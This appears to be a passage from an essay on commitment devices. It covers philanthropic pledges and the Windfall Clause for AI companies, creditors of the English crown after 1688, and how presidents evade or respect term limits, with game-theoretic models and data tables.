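Signers who have died are a better test, and their record is also poor. The institute counts 22 American signers who have died, including some who joined after 2010, and finds that eight gave away at least half their wealth, either while alive or through their estates. One signer, the businessman Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire $8 billion while he was alive. Some of the estates are still being settled, so the count could rise. A donor who plans to give through a will can usually change it until death.

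A firmer-sounding promise did not bind Buffett either. In 2006 he wrote that he was "irrevocably committing" to give Berkshire Hathaway shares to the Gates Foundation throughout his lifetime, but he attached conditions that would release him if they were not met. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Warren Buffett Has Given $50.7 Billion Toward Historic Multibillion-Dollar Pledges* lists them: Bill Gates or Melinda French Gates had to remain alive and active in running the foundation, and each year the foundation had to spend the value of his previous gift plus 5% of its net assets.

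Buffett stopped for another reason. Lake (2026), in *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*, reports that he first paused the gift to await a review of the foundation's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Two weeks later he ended it, explaining that his children were now ready to distribute his wealth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*, reports that the remaining shares will go to foundations associated with his family. The money will therefore still go to charity, but not to the foundation that had his "irrevocable" promise.

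### Signing before the sale

A contract can deal with both kinds of failure. Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, asks members to promise to donate a percentage of what they personally receive when they sell shares in their companies. CharityJob's *About Founders Pledge* describes the promise as legally binding. A founder who loses interest in charity therefore still owes the money. It is due when the shares are sold, before the wealth has had years to grow faster than the founder gives it away.

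Altman (2016), in *YC and Founders Pledge*, told founders that joining Founders Pledge took about five minutes and cost nothing. According to the organization's *FAQ*, the minimum pledge is 5% of future proceeds, and the obligation is cancelled if the company fails. If a founder with a 2% chance of making $50 million pledges a tenth of it, her expected cost is $100,000 when she signs, but she owes $5 million if the company sells successfully.

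The pledge applies only if the founder makes money from her shares, so she also keeps some control over when she owes it, and she may never have to pay if she never sells.

Many similar promises are not binding. Columbia Business School's *What is the Founders' Pledge?* describes the school's version as an indication of intent with no legal force. The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in November 2026. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports, citing the listing documents, that the pledges are not legally binding and the founders can revoke them.

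Takvim also describes a stricter promise by the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can. Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year. Under that rule, he would give half of an income of £40,000 and 90% of an income of £200,000. Because the limit on what he keeps doesn't rise with his income, each raise increases the temptation to abandon the pledge.

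### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a contract for AI companies in which the share owed also rises with success. A company would promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rates would climb like income tax brackets as its profits grew relative to world output. In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

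| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate owed on that slice | Owed by the company in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe $488 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its profits. But when it signs, in 2019, it has perhaps a 1% chance of ever making that much, and any payments would start four decades later and then continue forever. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the promise has an expected cost of $649 million at signing, using a discount rate of about 10% a year. (At exactly 10%, the figure is nearer $1 billion, which hardly changes the argument.) If the chance were 20%, their estimate would rise to $13 billion, even if the payments started no sooner.

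Signing early also helps with company law. American directors must act in their company's interest, and courts judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been an absurd salary for a small company, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them. A board that waited until the windfall was near would be giving away a great deal of money, and its decision would be harder to defend.

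We can't infer much about whether the company will pay from the low cost of signing. When payment is due, breaking the promise would save it $488 billion a year, and it could spend a small part of that on lawyers, accountants or a move to a friendlier country. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies might use loopholes and strategic accounting, or refuse to pay. They think careful drafting could reduce the problem, but doubt that the clause can stop a company that intends to flout it.

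Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) are more hopeful in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their model of companies racing to build transformative AI, companies often benefit from joining the clause and rarely want to withdraw once they learn how capable their rivals are. However, learning who is ahead tests a company's commitment much less than having the money does.

Even a willing court might not order the company to pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis by a law student, warns that the company could argue that it should pay damages instead of keeping its promise. One suggested remedy is to promise a special class of shares rather than cash. Courts are more likely to enforce such a promise because the other party can't buy those shares anywhere else. Better still, the company could give the shares to an independent charity at the start, while they are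 worth little, so that the charity would have nothing left to collect when the profits came.

Anthropic adopted part of this idea in October 2026. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and another 2% for every 50% rise in its value above a set baseline. As with the Windfall Clause, the commitment can grow with the company's success. But the company wholly owns the fund, and its board may decline to add any of the later shares.

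## The English crown and its creditors after 1688

Lenders to a seventeenth-century king of England could not count on the courts to enforce his promises, because he appointed the judges and could dismiss them. They knew this, and English kings struggled to borrow. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, William of Orange took the throne from James II. He and his wife Mary then ruled on terms that gave Parliament far more control over the government. By 1697 the government owed nearly £17 million, up from about £1 million in 1688. Economic historians still disagree about how much of the increase was due to the new limits on the crown.

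### A promise the king could break alone

A ruler strong enough to enforce other people's contracts is also strong enough to ignore his own. This gives him a commitment problem, because lenders can see that once he has their money, he may be better off not repaying it. So they lend him little, or only for short periods, or not at all.

Kings are usually said to repay their lenders because they will not find new ones if they cheat. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, accept that reputation restrains rulers, but say it can fail in two situations. The first is when a ruler finds another source of money. Edward I, for example, seized the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate there on a larger scale. The second is war, when a king who may lose his throne this year needs money more than ever and cares little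 about what he could borrow in ten years.

The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, had a poor record even in peacetime. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They then received no interest for several years, and the crown cut the rate to 8% without asking them. It finally repaid them in 1628. Lenders took part in such "forced loans" under threat. In 1626 the crown imprisoned leading refusers or conscripted them for service abroad. The Stuarts also dismissed chief justices who ruled against them. (Control of the judges matters again when presidents try to remove limits on their own tenure.)

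The most famous default was the Stop of the Exchequer, named after the royal treasury. In 1672, Charles II suspended repayment of more than £1 million of short-term debt. This broke his promise to repay, which was a unilateral limit. He converted the debt into long-term loans, but much of the interest on these was still unpaid in 1688.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, points out that when Charles was short of money and defaulted on debts he had taken on alone, he still honoured the loans that Parliament had authorized. Parliament could have responded to a default on those loans by refusing him taxes.

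### The lending game

Suppose default would cost a king £1.1 million in lost future loans and other trouble, and lenders want 10% annual interest. If he borrows £1 million, he will owe £1.1 million after a year. Default would cost him just as much, so assume he pays. If he borrows £2 million, he will owe £2.2 million, and defaulting leaves him £1.1 million better off. Lenders can work this out beforehand, so they lend him at most £1 million.

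In general, he repays a loan of L at an interest rate of r only while

L × (1 + r) ≤ C,

where C is his cost of undoing the promise. What he gains by defaulting is the debt itself, so C has to keep up as the debt grows.

Charging more interest doesn't solve the lenders' problem. At 20% interest, a loan of £1 million would leave the king owing £1.2 million, and he would default, so the most they could safely lend him would fall to about £917,000. Cox concludes from economists' models of such loans that lenders protect themselves from an untrustworthy ruler mainly by lending less, and only secondarily by charging more interest.

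Lenders will lend a king £10 million at 10% only if he would lose at least the £11 million he owes by defaulting. No single lender can make him lose that much. If he defaults on one of ten equal creditors and the other nine go on lending, he keeps most of his credit, but he loses all of it if the ten refuse him together. If they can also persuade the assembly that votes his taxes to refuse him, he may lose much of his revenue too. A joint refusal hurts him more as his government spends more and relies more on loans, so in this case the penalty for default can grow along with the debt.

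### What Parliament took from the crown

North and Weingast argue that the settlement after 1688 made it harder for the crown to default, roughly as follows. Parliament had long claimed control over taxation, but the Stuarts had got round this by collecting customs without its consent and by selling monopolies and titles. After the revolution, Parliament reasserted its exclusive right to raise new taxes, restricted the crown's independent income and gained the right to audit spending. The king lost his power to make law by proclamation. Judges came to serve during good behaviour, so he could no longer dismiss them for ruling against him. The Bill of Rights of 1689 also forbade him to keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

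After 1688, the king could no longer change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, which represented wealthy people. He also knew that Parliament's supporters had already dethroned two kings, Charles I and James II. In return, Parliament agreed to vote enough taxes to run the government, which removed much of his reason to default.

Parliament also changed how the government borrowed. It began to attach a new tax to each long-term loan and reserve the proceeds for the interest. In 1694, when the government needed another large loan, it invited the subscribers to incorporate as the Bank of England. The Bank managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the crown without Parliament's explicit consent. Investors took up the whole loan within about two weeks, faster than its promoters had expected.

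The Bank of England needed the government's interest payments to pay its own creditors. If the government had defaulted on its old loans, it would have ruined the institution through which it was raising new ones. Lenders no longer had to organize a joint refusal to lend, because the Bank's failure would have had much the same effect.

Parliament could in principle have cheated the lenders itself. North and Weingast argue that the settlement guarded against this by giving several parties a veto. Only the crown could propose spending, only Parliament could grant the money, and the courts were independent of both. They add that the commercially minded Whigs, who led the governing coalition, had their own reasons to want limited government.

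### More debt and a stronger state

Before the revolution, the crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at rates between 6% and 30%, while Holland was borrowing £5 million long term at 4%. North and Weingast show how quickly England's debt then grew, although they warn that their pre-1688 figures are rough. The last column divides each year's debt by that year's spending.

| Year | Government debt (£ million) | Government spending (£ million) | Debt in years of spending |
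|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1697 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 1700 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 1714 | 36.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 1720 | 54.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 1750 | 78.0 | 7.2 | 10.8 |

Repudiating the whole debt would have saved the government about seven months' spending in 1688 and almost eleven years' worth by 1750. Investors kept lending as the temptation to default grew, and they accepted lower rates. The government paid 14% on a long-term loan in January 1693, between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, 5% in 1721 and 3% in 1731. North and Weingast reason that a borrower who wants much more money but pays a lower interest rate must have become a safer risk.

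The limits on the crown also made the state more powerful. Cox reports that tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. William had far more money to spend than the Stuarts, though less say over how to spend it than they had wanted. He used the taxes and loans to fight France from 1689 to 1697, and North and Weingast think England could not have beaten France without them.

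William could probably not have borrowed so much without the limit, so he had a strong reason to keep it, and each new war renewed that reason. A locked savings account, by contrast, gives its owner nothing she couldn't have had by leaving her money alone. Unlike the US debt ceiling and Germany's debt brake, the settlement didn't try to set a maximum for the debt. It made the crown less able to take its lenders' money, but did nothing to protect the French or the taxpayers who paid for the wars.

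### Interest rates and party politics

Interest rates are the weakest part of North and Weingast's evidence. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt* (Sussman and Yafeh 2006) finds that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. They also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that conditions common to both countries explain some of the movement. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that protected property less, and its debt per head stayed below Holland's until around 1780. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

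Cox's reply follows from the lending game. If lenders refuse long loans to a king they don't trust, there is no earlier long-term rate to compare with the later ones, and any improvement should appear first in the amount they lend. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693. The debt was £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Investors demanded high interest on this unfamiliar debt at first, but by Sussman and Yafeh's own figures the rate fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699.

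The amounts borrowed are better evidence than the interest rates, but William was fighting an expensive war and would have tried to borrow more under any constitution. Cox compares the loans that Parliament authorized. Parliament authorized none during Charles II's war with the Dutch in 1672–74, but in 1699 and 1700, after William's war had ended, it authorized loans worth about 46% of the crown's annual income. Parliament's new role thus outlasted the emergency, though nobody can say how much William could have borrowed under the old rules.

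Cox also argues that Parliament gained a veto over new borrowing, not over default as North and Weingast suppose. If the tax set aside for a loan brought in too little, either the king or Parliament could cause a partial default by refusing to agree to a new tax, and the other could not prevent it with a veto.

Parliament won this veto by keeping the king short of secure income. It had granted James II most of his revenue for life, but it gave William the customs revenue for six months, then another six months, one year, four years and five years. Cox estimates that the revenue Parliament could cut off, discounted for the delay before it could do so, was worth about 7% of James's annual income and 69% of William's. William resisted parliamentary control of the national debt until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and part of his customs revenue was about to expire. His growing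 ambitions strengthened the limit on his power because they made him more dependent on the people who could enforce it.

Cox thinks the threat of dethronement mattered little, because removing a king was dangerous. Cutting off his money was also risky, since an army in the field might then lose the war. Parliament instead learned to force out ministers by threatening to withhold funds. The threat was more credible when aimed at a minister, because Parliament could punish him without a civil war or a military defeat.

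But a veto protects lenders only if those who hold it want the lenders repaid. In *Partisan politics and public debt*, Stasavage (2007) finds that the government's credibility after 1688 depended more immediately on party preferences than on institutions. In his account, the revolution in public finance was secure only from 1715, when the Whigs began a long period of one-party rule. According to a summary of his work in MR Online, lenders had reason to worry about Parliament because taxes fell mainly on landowners, who could have paid less if the state had defaulted. Within the Whig party, however, landowners agreed to fund the debt in exchange for the votes of party members who held it.

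Stasavage adds that the Whigs shared positions on religion and foreign policy, and that their leaders had ways to make members vote together. A Whig landowner who favoured default would therefore have put the rest of his party's programme at risk. On this view, France would probably have gained little credibility by copying English institutions early, because its factions were aligned differently. In *Political and Institutional Development in England*, Koyama (2026) likewise explains English constitutional change from Magna Carta to 1688 by the coalitions that political elites formed.

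Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, goes further and calls the Bill of Rights insignificant. Cox agrees that on taxation the Bill mostly repeated rights Parliament already claimed, but replies that Parliament used short grants on a new scale, which gave those rights much more force.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than North and Weingast's view that the revolution made property in general more secure. Sussman notes in *Financial Developments in London* that the economic historian Gregory Clark found no significant change in the return on capital, and Cox agrees that the enforcement of ordinary property rights changed little. But from 1693, investors made the crown large long-term loans, which they had never willingly made to the Stuarts. The king could no longer raise such loans alone, and a Parliament in which creditors were well represented backed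 the debt. It is harder to tell how much the constitution would have achieved without the Whigs.

### Who bound whom

Writers have long described constitutions as precommitments. The philosopher Baruch Spinoza compared kings who tell their judges to disregard even the king to Ulysses, who ordered his crew to ignore his pleas. The political theorist Jon Elster used the comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens* but later decided he had taken it too seriously.

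In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster credits his change of mind partly to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too extreme, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. His example is the French constitution of 1791. Louis XVI had massed troops around Versailles while the constituent assembly was meeting there, so the assembly barred him from stationing any within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The constitution gave the king a veto, but not over the constitution itself. England's ban on an unauthorized peacetime army is a close parallel.

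By this standard, James II did not bind himself in 1688. William III comes closer to having done so. He conceded control of borrowing in 1693 because he wanted money he could not otherwise get, much as Schelling's house buyer improved his bargain by giving up an option. But he was under heavy pressure, and his successors inherited limits they had not chosen.

Parliament bound itself to some extent when it reserved taxes for particular loans, and again in 1706, when it left all proposals for new charges on the public revenue to ministers. Elster allows that a majority can bind itself by restricting a government drawn from its own ranks, as the Czech parliament did in 1992 when it barred the government from directing the central bank. Britain moved closer to that case as ministers came to depend on Parliament's support. But Elster observes that nothing outside a society can hold it to its promises,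 apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Parliament and the king together could repeal any of these statutes, so much of the restraint had to come from the need to borrow again.

*Ulysses Rebound* argues that a commitment need not be self-imposed. A lender in 1694 might have agreed, since she needed to know whether the king could default and had less reason to care who had restrained him.

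The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, makes a different objection, which Kis (2009) sets out in detail in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. Unlike Ulysses, a community that binds its successors usually can't claim to be thinking more clearly now than it will later. Its members disagree in good faith about what is right, and a later majority that wants to change the rules may just hold different views. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. For Waldron, there may be no good answer in politics. He adds that the crew carry out an exact order, whereas judges who enforce a constitution must interpret abstract principles and so make decisions of their own.

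The comparison with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before the Sirens could bewitch him, can't show that the revolution settlement deserved to last. Many Tories rejected much of the 1688 revolution because they disagreed with it, not because their judgment was impaired. A landowner of 1720 could also fairly ask why he should pay for a war that an earlier Parliament had chosen. Waldron's point about interpretation has less force here, because some of the rules protecting lenders were quite exact. Particular taxes paid the interest on particular loans, and the Bank of England could not lend to the crown without Parliament's consent.

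Kis replies that precommitment may make sense even for people who all think clearly, if it binds them to a procedure that is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. Requiring Parliament's agreement before the king could change a loan might pass this test, since a king at war is a poor judge of whether he should repay. But a Parliament that represented the wealthy was likely to protect creditors better than it protected anyone else. North and Weingast acknowledge that the settlement's designers worried far more about restraining the king than about restraining Parliament. As the crown lost power in the later eighteenth century, the checks on Parliament weakened too.

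## Presidential term limits

A presidential term limit caps how long one person may hold a country's highest office, most often at two terms of four to seven years each. Presidents usually gain power while in office. After eight or ten years, a president may have appointed most of the senior judges, generals and election officials, and may have power over the legislators who would have to vote on a longer stay. A president's success tends to make the people who could enforce the limit more dependent on the president, whereas William III's ambitions made him more dependent on the people who could enforce the limits on him.

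Term limits are common enough for researchers to count how often they hold. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) reports that 43% of the world's constitutions limit how long the executive can serve, and where voters elect the president directly, more than 60% do. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2010) describes such limits as precommitments by which a country gives up the chance to keep a popular leader later. However, as in England after 1688, the people who write the limit are often not the ones it restrains.

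### What a ruler's allies can threaten

Some of the clearest work on these limits models dictators, who have no independent court above them. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, considers a dictator who shares power with allies. The dictator can use his position to gain power at their expense, and they can threaten a coup to deter him. The threat still works in what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, but in an established one the dictator has grown too strong for his allies to remove.

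Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, work out when the threat is credible. A ruler holds a share λ of a country's political power, and local notables hold the rest. Governing takes a share κ, so a ruler with less must recruit allies who hold the missing κ − λ by promising them part of the proceeds. Nobody can enforce this promise from above, because an authority strong enough to do so would be a rival. If he cheats, the allies' only recourse is to join a challenger.

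The challenger has to assemble κ without the ruler. Notables outside the ruling group hold 1 − κ, so even if they all join, another 2κ − 1 must come from the ruler's own allies. As a fraction of those allies, this is

ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

Suppose that governing takes 60% of the power in the country.

| Ruler's share of power | Allies' share | Fraction of allies who must defect |
|---|---|---|
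| 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | Too few even if all defect |

As the ruler grows stronger, he needs fewer allies, and a larger fraction of them must turn on him together for a rebellion to succeed. Governing takes 60% of the power, so once he holds more than 40%, everyone else combined has too little to replace him.

Each ally must also guess what the others will do. A loyal ally receives b from the ruler if the rebellion fails, and nothing if it succeeds. A rebel receives whatever the challenger offers, minus a punishment r if the rebellion fails. (The model assumes that a defeated challenger still rewards his followers, perhaps in exile.) Allies hear about the offer secretly and form slightly different estimates of it. One who is exactly undecided can't tell whether the others are keener than he is, so he treats every level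 of turnout as equally likely and puts the chance of failure at ρ*. Loyalty is then worth ρ* × b to him, and rebellion is worth the offer minus ρ* × r. He rebels if the offer is greater than

ρ* × (b + r).

If the ruler cheats, b drops to zero and a smaller offer will persuade his allies to rebel, which gives him a reason not to cheat. But this deterrent weakens as he gains power, because a rebellion then needs more of the allies to succeed. With a punishment of 10, cheated allies will rebel for any offer above 4 if the rebellion needs 40% of them, but the offer must exceed 6.7 if it needs two thirds.

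The ruler compares what he would save by not paying his allies with the value of his future in office, multiplied by the chance that he will lose that future by cheating. This is the earlier test, G(p) ≤ C(p), where C(p) is now the expected loss from rebellion. Boix and Svolik note that a stronger ruler also has fewer allies to pay, so he gains less by cheating, and growing stronger could at first either raise or lower his net incentive to cheat. Once no rebellion can succeed, however, C(p) is zero and any saving is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

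The allies also can't see the accounts. The ruler may be lying when he says there is nothing to share, so they have to threaten rebellion whenever the money fails to arrive, even in a year when he is telling the truth. If a council or legislature reviews the accounts, the allies don't have to make these threats. Boix and Svolik show that power-sharing survives in a wider range of conditions with such a body, though not after the ruler has become too strong. A term limit has a similar advantage because, as Versteeg and colleagues point out, anyone can tell when a president has overstayed. It also gives ambitious politicians a reason to wait their turn rather than plot.

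The formal rules of the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, hardly changed after Stalin's purges of 1936–38, but Stalin now decided who attended and when and where it met. Between 1950 and 1952, when he was in poor health and often away from Moscow, his colleagues met without him about 40 times a year and kept to regular membership and agendas. The balance of power probably explains the difference, since the written rules can't.

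Boix and Svolik's statistics on dictatorships since 1950 are less decisive, because nobody can measure λ directly. Boix and Svolik reason that a dictator whose country exports a single product can seize the revenue easily and needs few allies. Such a dictator had about a 1 in 28 chance each year of creating a legislature, compared with 1 in 8 for a dictator with a highly diversified economy. But dependence on oil exports, which ought to show the same pattern, had no clear effect.

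### How presidents get past a limit

Versteeg and colleagues identified 234 dates between 2000 and August 2018, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to end. A president who extended his time in office and then reached the new limit is counted twice. They found 60 attempts to stay in office, all by or for men. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. Roughly two thirds of the attempts succeeded.

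None of the 60 involved openly ignoring the constitution. The table sorts them by the main method.

| Method | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Get courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor and control him | 6 | 33% |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

Apart from amendment, each method has so few cases that the percentages mean little. Still, amendment is the most common method, and it fails surprisingly often. It gives a president a firm legal basis for staying in office, but he must publicly win a large majority for it, which gives opponents something to organize against. Amendments failed mostly because of popular resistance. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters set fire to the parliament building on the day of the vote, and Blaise Compaoré, who had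 ruled for 27 years, fled the country. Protesters in Paraguay burned the congress in 2017, and the plan to allow re-election collapsed.

Courts did much less to stop these attempts. By the researchers' count, Colombia's Constitutional Court is the only one to have halted an attempt, when it blocked President Álvaro Uribe's bid for a third term in 2010. The court in Niger ruled against President Mamadou Tandja, who ignored the ruling. Courts were involved in 30% of the successful attempts, generally by approving the president's interpretation of the law. The Stuart kings dismissed judges, but a president who has been in office for ten years may not need to, since he has appointed most of them himself.

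A president who tries to control his successor faces the same commitment problem as Schelling's kidnapper, because the presidency gives the successor the power to break his promise to obey. Vladimir Putin succeeded with Dmitry Medvedev, who served as Russia's president from 2008 to 2012 and then stepped aside. Most other presidents who tried this failed.

Elkins and colleagues study a much longer historical record and conclude that term limits hold remarkably often, at least in democracies. Versteeg and colleagues sound less optimistic, but the findings are compatible. If a third of presidents try to stay and two thirds of those succeed, a little over a fifth overstay and the rest leave.

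### Who has to agree

A constitutional limit can be very hard to change on paper without being hard to change in practice. Changing Rwanda's required the support of three quarters of each chamber of parliament and a majority in a referendum. In 2015, 3.6 million people, out of about 6 million voters, signed petitions asking parliament to let President Paul Kagame run again. Parliament agreed overwhelmingly, as did more than 98% of those who voted in the referendum. Kagame waited until after the referendum to announce that he would run, and presented his decision as deference to the people. He was popular, but few Rwandans in public life could have opposed him safely, so the number of signatures he needed is a poor measure of how hard they were to get.

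Whether legislators refuse to let a president stay depends partly on what they expect to happen to them. McKie's *Comparative Continuismo* covers 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who reached the end of their terms, 30% of whom tried to stay. The published version covers 221. According to *Comparative Political Studies*, the Kellogg Institute's announcement of the published article, the trend in electoral competition best predicts what happens. Where elections are one-sided, presidents tend to abolish the limit. Where they are somewhat closer, presidents get one more term, and where they are truly competitive, the attempt fails.

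This fits the model of the ruler and his allies quite well. A legislator in a dominant party will need the president's favour for years to come, so voting against him is dangerous. A legislator who might lose the next election has to consider angry voters and what an opposition government would do to those who had helped the president. But the level of competition depends partly on the president's power, since a president who controls the legislature can usually tilt the elections too. The pattern is therefore useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that closer elections alone would save a limit.

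The voting procedure may also matter. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines whether presidents are more likely to respect a limit when the two chambers of a legislature vote on amendments separately or together. In the Philippines around 2009, for example, members of the House of Representatives wanted to change the rules so that both chambers would vote as one body, and many observers believed the purpose was to keep President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo in office. Elkins and colleagues note that the House had 254 members and the Senate 24. A three-quarters majority of the combined 278 would have been 209 votes, so the House could have passed an amendment that every senator opposed, while the Senate could have blocked it if the chambers voted separately.

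Some constitutions try to punish officials for even proposing to change term limits. In Honduras, an official who proposed changing the ban on re-election lost his office immediately. The army flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country in 2009 after he called for a referendum on rewriting the constitution. Yet in 2015 the country's supreme court set the ban aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández went on to win a second term.

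Elkins and colleagues suggest that an older device may work better. Bolivia's constitution of 1880 applied any change to the president's term only to later presidents. Unless a sitting president has the votes to repeal such a clause first, it removes his reason for wanting the change, rather than making the change harder.

### China's two terms

China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. The limit was part of a wider power-sharing arrangement after Mao Zedong's death. The World (2022), reporting on research by Leber and colleagues, describes the arrangement as lasting more than three decades and attributes it to an "old guard" of senior figures. They had long experience and their own loyal followers, and could restrain a leader if they trusted one another enough to act together.

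China's written term limit applied to the presidency, but power there lies mainly with the general secretary of the Communist Party and the chairman of the military commission, and neither of those posts had a fixed limit. Deng Xiaoping, the dominant leader of the 1980s, was never president.

Removing China's presidential term limit required a two-thirds vote of the National People's Congress, whose delegates the party effectively selects. In late February 2018 the party published proposed constitutional amendments, including one that removed the limit, and on March 11 the Congress approved them by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. The change hurt politicians who might have succeeded Xi Jinping and retired leaders who owed their influence to regular turnover. But Xi's anti-corruption campaign had already brought down several powerful figures, and anyone who objected would have struggled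 to find out safely who else did. Xi began a third term as president in 2023.

Versteeg and colleagues observe that the Chinese government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it. They argue that Xi still sought a vote to change the term limit because a breach of a numerical rule is obvious to everybody. The limit therefore forced him to ask permission, although the people he asked could not refuse.

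### Mexico's single term

Porfirio Díaz seized power in Mexico in 1876 under the slogan of no re-election. He obeyed a ban on consecutive terms by giving way to an ally in 1880, but after returning in 1884 he had the ban repealed and stayed in office until the revolution forced him out in 1911. The constitution of 1917 barred presidents from ever serving again. Ten years later, supporters of former president Álvaro Obregón changed it so that he could return. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office.

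That left President Plutarco Elías Calles with generals and regional bosses, none of whom could dominate the others. Boix and Svolik treat this rough balance as the condition for what followed. In 1929 Calles brought the competing groups into a single national party. About a quarter of the army revolted in response and lost, and there was no further insurrection of that kind. In 1933 Mexico restored the absolute ban on a second term. Calles hoped to keep governing through his successors, and for some years he did, until President Lázaro Cárdenas deported him in 1936.

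Mexico's ban on presidential reelection is still in force, although the same party held the presidency until 2000. Repeal needed two thirds of Congress and most of the state legislatures, and for decades the party controlled nearly all of them. If it had united behind its president, it could have repealed the ban in a few months. But then every minister who hoped to be the next president would have lost his chance, and his followers would have lost the jobs they expected from him. In return for leaving on time, the president had enormous authority for six years and largely chose his successor.

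Boix and Svolik add that a president under Mexico's term limit could not build a permanent and growing base of support. The limit thus kept presidents from gaining the power they would have needed to remove it. A limit that allows two or three terms gives a president much longer to win the support of judges, generals and legislators.

### From custom to amendment in the United States

The American founders nearly gave the president a single seven-year term, and Thomas Jefferson complained that the final constitution had no term limit. For almost 150 years the country relied on custom. George Washington left office in 1797 after two terms, and later presidents followed his example, though Ulysses Grant tried for a third nomination in 1880 and Theodore Roosevelt ran for a third term in 1912.

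The two-term custom was a unilateral limit, and only voters could punish a president who broke it. In 1940, with war spreading in Europe, Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term and won 38 of the 48 states. He won again in 1944. He had grown much more powerful since 1933, but the wartime emergency also made many voters want an experienced leader. Voters never had to agree in advance on what would count as an emergency.

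Roosevelt died in April 1945. In 1947 a Congress with new Republican majorities proposed the 22nd Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Republicans had the most obvious motive, having lost to Roosevelt four times. The states ratified the amendment in 1951. It exempted Harry Truman, the sitting president, so no incumbent had to give up the chance to run again.

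Repealing the Twenty-second Amendment would take two thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 states can prevent it. Those who would lose from repeal include the opposition party and every politician in the president's own party who wants the job. Unlike China's delegates, many of these people hold offices that the president can't take away. In January 2025 a Republican congressman proposed an amendment that would let Donald Trump run for a third term, and Congress has not passed it. However, the wording of the Twenty-second Amendment may leave a gap. The legal scholar Akhil Amar has argued, as Versteeg and colleagues recount, that a president and vice president could trade places and share power for up to 16 years, because the amendment restricts only election to the presidency.

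### Attempts since 2018

Presidents have continued to use the methods in the table. Defense One's *The World Is Experiencing a New Form of Autocracy* (2020) describes how Putin, who was due to leave office in 2024, began changing the Russian constitution four years before then. The 2020 amendments reset his term count and allow him to stay until 2036.

El Salvador removed its term limit in stages, each of which made the next easier. In 2021, legislators allied with President Nayib Bukele replaced the judges of the constitutional court, and the new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term. He won easily in 2024. The constitution still required two successive legislatures to approve any amendment, which meant waiting for another election. Bukele's party removed this requirement, and in July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election.

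In Senegal, by contrast, President Macky Sall ruled out a third term in July 2023, after deadly protests. In February 2024 he postponed the election of his successor, but the Constitutional Council struck down the delay, and he left office in April. The court helped enforce the end of his tenure, though he had already seen from the protests that staying might provoke more unrest.

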